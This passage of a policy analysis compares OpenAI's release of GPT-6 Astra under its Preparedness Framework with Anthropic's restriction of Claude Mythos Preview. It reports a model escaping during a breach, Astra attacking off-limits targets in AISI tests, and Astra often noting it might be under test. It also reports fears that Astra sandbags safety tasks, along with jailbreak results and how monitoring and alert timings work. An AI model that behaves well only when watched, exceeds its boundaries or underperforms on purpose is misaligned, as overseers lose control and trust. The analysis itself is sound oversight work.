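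A court has yet to rule on these allegations, but the case could produce evidence that neither the graders nor the Midas Project had, because the state can demand internal records. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has so far answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

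## Two release decisions of 2026 set against the frameworks

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested far more of the Preparedness Framework than the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had. Astra reached the Critical level, at which the framework calls for a halt in development. Five months earlier, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. In both cases, the leaders' decision can be compared with what the company's framework required.

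### From first doubts to release

The Hugging Face breach in July shaped the Astra release, although OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the breach. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had its production safeguards off during the breach as part of its testing procedure. OpenAI was also not monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported.

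Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that let them run code or reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It was introducing stricter controls, including isolated testing environments, encrypted model weights and monitoring wherever Astra worked as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

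On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra projects that did not yet meet the new security standard. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

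It is unclear how much of this slowdown the framework caused. OpenAI told reporters in August that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach. But on September 1, it wrote that the two-week pause had followed the breach and given it time to secure its training systems. The company would probably have paused some training even if Astra had stayed below Critical.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and in the same post concluded that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. On September 3 it released Astra to a limited set of organizations, with ChatGPT subscribers and business customers to follow within days. The release came 27 days after OpenAI first announced its doubts.

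### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI based the finding on automated tests, assessments by its own experts and work by an outside security company. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, scored 78.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Astra may have learned about these older flaws in training. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that, in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one.

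OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 39.0% of the time and Sol 5.5%. With only 20 flaws, neither figure is precise, but the gap is wide. During the test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. These discoveries matter more for the Critical threshold than the score, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws.

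The expert assessments, which produced the browser and operating-system attacks described earlier, came closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, then supervised it for safety and checked its results without offering ideas or direction. Astra could divide the work among as many as 64 subagents. It took 29 hours to defeat a copy of the browser that, the specialists then realized, lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and did not name the products.

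The outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real products, compared with 34 for Sol, and some of the flaws were new and severe. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI could have rated Astra below Critical on this evidence. One route to the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system in detail. A company trying to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's results to argue that the model fell short. OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion, and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with it in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. The rating was also less of an obstacle to release than it would have been in early August,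 because by September 1 OpenAI had decided that it could release a Critical model.

### The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient

#### Jailbreaks

On a fixed set of prompts written to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol. The comparison overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI had used other AI models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, so any new model was likely to do somewhat better.

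The figures also cover only the model's own refusals. In the released product, filters check conversations as well, and for some higher-risk uses a detector monitors the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer. Four private companies attacked the model and its safeguards together and found no jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's rules without badly reducing the model's hacking ability.

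OpenAI's own testers, who could read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules behind its safeguards, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks. OpenAI added protections against these and continued testing. The failure of the four companies is therefore only moderately reassuring. A criminal would not normally have the information OpenAI's testers had, but could keep trying for months after the release.

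#### Off-limits targets

OpenAI designed another test in response to the Hugging Face breach. The models in that incident had been working on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI took some of the hardest problems and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. A model that could not solve its assigned problem might attack the planted target instead.

Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the off-limits targets in 56% of tests, while Astra tried in none. OpenAI's other launch documents give 55.4% and 48% for Sol, but all of them give zero for Astra.

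Critics disagreed with OpenAI about what the drop to zero meant. Mowshowitz argued that Astra had probably recognized the planted target as a trap, and that such a sudden drop in a situation where the model would certainly be caught was more alarming than a moderate one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that OpenAI had suppressed particular kinds of misbehavior without changing the motives behind them. Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that the improvement came from general techniques that predated the breach, and that the test was unlike anything in Astra's reinforcement learning.

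Chen's reply answers the charge that OpenAI trained Astra to pass this test, but it does not rule out that Astra learned more generally to behave well when it might be watched. Tests designed by outsiders are useful here, and the results of two of them made the zero look less impressive.

Britain's AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off. When Astra was not told whether the internet was off-limits, it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or about 12%. When it was explicitly told that the internet was off-limits, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so AISI could not tell whether it would also attack real targets.

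Apollo Research also tested Astra and concluded that its low rate of misbehavior was not substantial evidence in either direction. Apollo had limited time, and in 41% of samples Astra's output mentioned that the model might be in a test.

AISI's results suggest that clear instructions make a large difference. A company that ran ten such tasks would have about a 72% chance of at least one attack on an outside target at a rate of 12%, and about a 4% chance at a rate of 0.4%. But users will not always remember to state every boundary, and the off-limits test was supposed to show that Astra respects the unstated ones.

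On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations. The card now says that finding no failures in these tests does not show that Astra will respect restrictions in every setting. The off-limits test covered only two planted services. Chen conceded that OpenAI should have explained its evidence better in the original card.

#### Restricted access and monitoring

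OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most dangerous skills. The public version helps with tasks such as reviewing and repairing code but usually refuses to write a working attack, even to prove that a flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such requests with public access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the advanced functions, and OpenAI planned to extend Daybreak Blue over the following weeks.

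The difference between 2.4% and 92% shows that the restriction has a large effect and that much depends on it. The model still has the ability, so OpenAI's protection relies partly on checking customers properly and keeping criminals out of customers' accounts. OpenAI lists hijacked accounts among the threats it considered. Daybreak Blue also has limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of more advanced hacking.

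OpenAI added automated monitoring that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation if the model seems to be doing something the user did not authorize. The monitoring cannot automatically pause some requests that outside software sends to the model. At release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol.

Inside the company, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The response could therefore take an hour, which is short compared with the 12 hours Astra needed to take over the operating system but would be too slow to stop a model from deleting data or copying a password.

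### Did OpenAI follow its own rules?

The table compares the main rules that applied to Astra with what OpenAI did.

| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Paused some training and any Astra work that did not meet new controls; continued smaller training runs and tests |
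| Expectation that OpenAI will update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced on August 18 that it would revise the framework, but released Astra under the 2025 version |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development | Added isolation, encryption, monitoring and a required alignment test before internal use |
| Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before deployment | Concluded that they did, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by OpenAI's leadership |
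| Publication of test results, safeguards and reasons for the decision | Published a system card on the day of release |

#### The promise to halt

OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not halt it. Whether it broke its promise depends on when the promise took effect and what "specified" means.

OpenAI's best defense on timing is that its promise to halt development applies only to a model that has reached Critical. The company did not announce that finding until September 1, when it also considered its safeguards sufficient, so it no longer had a reason to halt. But this reading would let a company keep developing a dangerous model until it confirmed the danger. OpenAI has also treated models as High when it could not rule that level out. If it had applied the same caution to its promise, it would have halted development by August 7.

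OpenAI could also argue that it had specified the necessary controls by August 7, because it paused any Astra work that did not meet them. On this reading, work that met the controls could continue without breaking the promise. But the company was still working on its standards later that month. On September 1, it wrote that it had held back some larger training runs while it "established higher bars" for the safety and security of their training environment. Smaller runs continued under stricter controls.

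A partial halt may have been a better policy than a complete stop. OpenAI needed to run Astra to test its safeguards, and it moved safety research to the new secure systems first. A complete stop could have delayed that research too. But the framework makes no exception for safety work or small training runs. OpenAI could have added such an exception in the revision it expected to make before any model reached Critical.

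#### The missing standard and the missing update

OpenAI did not publish a Critical standard before it released Astra. Its posts and system card described many of its new controls, but not what a control must achieve to meet that standard. The framework requires OpenAI to specify the standard but not to publish it, so the company may have a complete version in its internal documents. The system card contains only a summary of the Safeguards Report, because some details could help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a Critical standard existed when OpenAI restarted the large training run.

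OpenAI did not publish the update before the release either. On August 18, it wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and 16 days later it released Astra under that framework. OpenAI had expected but not promised the update, so it broke no commitment, but it judged its first Critical model by rules it already considered incomplete.

#### OpenAI's justification

OpenAI argued that several weeks of work had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It pointed to Astra's refusals and behavior in the new tests, the added monitoring, and the limits on advanced cyber functions. Based on later tests, it also believed that even its older production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It argued that defenders need models like Astra to find and repair flaws before attackers use them.

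The argument about the breach supports the public release better than it supports internal development. Customers would always use Astra with production safeguards, whereas the breach happened because OpenAI had turned them off for a test. Future tests of dangerous abilities will often require turning them off again, so the safety of those tests depends on OpenAI's new isolation and monitoring.

In its September 1 post, OpenAI described the Critical level as requiring stronger safeguards during development and before release. It did not mention the promise to halt, explain why a partial pause was enough, or estimate the remaining risk.

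According to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the company went through its standard testing process with the US government, which asked for no changes. But around the time of the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "caution is warranted" and that no one fully understood the consequences of such capable AI, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*.

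#### The critics' reading

Celia Ford of Transformer, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made the harshest criticism, arguing that OpenAI knew its most important evidence for Astra's alignment was questionable and calling the launch irresponsible. Mowshowitz did not think the release was irresponsible, but he objected to OpenAI's claim that Astra was the most aligned model in the world. That claim is much broader than OpenAI's test result, which was that Astra scored better than Sol.

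Some of the concern came from inside the company. Marcus Williams of OpenAI considered Astra significantly better aligned than Sol, but was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing poor work on safety tasks it disliked. His concern may not have reached the people who approved the release, and the system card does not record whether anyone in the Safety Advisory Group dissented.

Mowshowitz also doubted that the pauses had achieved much. Soon after the release, OpenAI disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since August 28, the day it restarted the large run. By September 5, a group of about 10,000 agents running on that model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems. If a company can produce a much stronger model in about a week, pausing training for a few weeks gives its safety researchers little extra time. The pause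 still had value if the new run was better protected than the old ones, but OpenAI ran thousands of agents on a model that had been in training for only days.

#### What decided the release

The framework influenced what OpenAI did by giving it a reason to look for Critical capability, a name for what it found, and a duty to protect the model during development. Without the Critical level, OpenAI might have secured its research systems after the breach and said nothing about Astra until launch.

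OpenAI's leaders used their own judgment to decide the rest, including how much training to stop, when to restart it and when the safeguards were good enough. Nobody could have predicted from the framework that Astra would be ready on September 3 rather than in November. OpenAI only partly applied its promise to halt and did not make the expected update, the two rules that would have constrained it most.

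### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's rules required less than OpenAI's, but Anthropic made the more restrictive decision. In April 2026, it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations for defensive work because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview. The policy has no cyber threshold, and the February rewrite removed the general promise that might have blocked a release. If Anthropic had offered the model to everyone, it would still have had to explain the model's risks and keep its existing protections against biological misuse.

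The outside tests of Mythos Preview described earlier don't explain the restriction either, because they measured skill at AI research rather than hacking.

OpenAI might have treated the same model very differently under its own rules. Mowshowitz presumed from Astra's results that it had the kind of hacking ability associated with Mythos, though no test compared them directly. If so, similar abilities led to a Critical rating and a partial halt at OpenAI but crossed no threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy. At Google, a model that reached the cyber threshold would have needed a safety case before external release.

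Anthropic's executives therefore deserve the credit for the restriction, and the case shows an advantage of leaving them room for judgment. They could respond to a danger even though their policy had no threshold for it. A company that did only what its policy required could have released the model.

The disadvantage became clearer as Anthropic released later models. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reported that on September 1, within hours of OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and reserved Mythos 5.1 for hand-picked organizations. A decision about one model had become a regular division between a public product and a restricted one. OpenAI made a similar division two days later by releasing Astra with its advanced cyber functions locked.

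The public product, Fable 5.1, was far from harmless. In a comparison that OpenAI published, it solved 30.4% of the ExploitGym problems, about the same as Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The companies' models may have run under different conditions, and the score does not measure how well Fable's safeguards work for ordinary customers. But the result suggests that deciding what to release publicly matters as much as deciding what to restrict.

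Anthropic's policy contains no rule for making that choice. The policy never required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, so it sets no conditions for relaxing the restriction. Anthropic could have opened the model to everyone in May or kept it restricted for years without breaking a commitment. AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its launch, so the executives' judgment had one less outside check.

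When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it could have published conditions for wider access that outsiders could check, such as a period in which hired attackers failed to get the model's help with unknown flaws, or time for software makers to repair the flaws it had found. Anthropic's leaders would still have decided when to restrict a model, but they would have had to explain lifting the restriction before those conditions were met.
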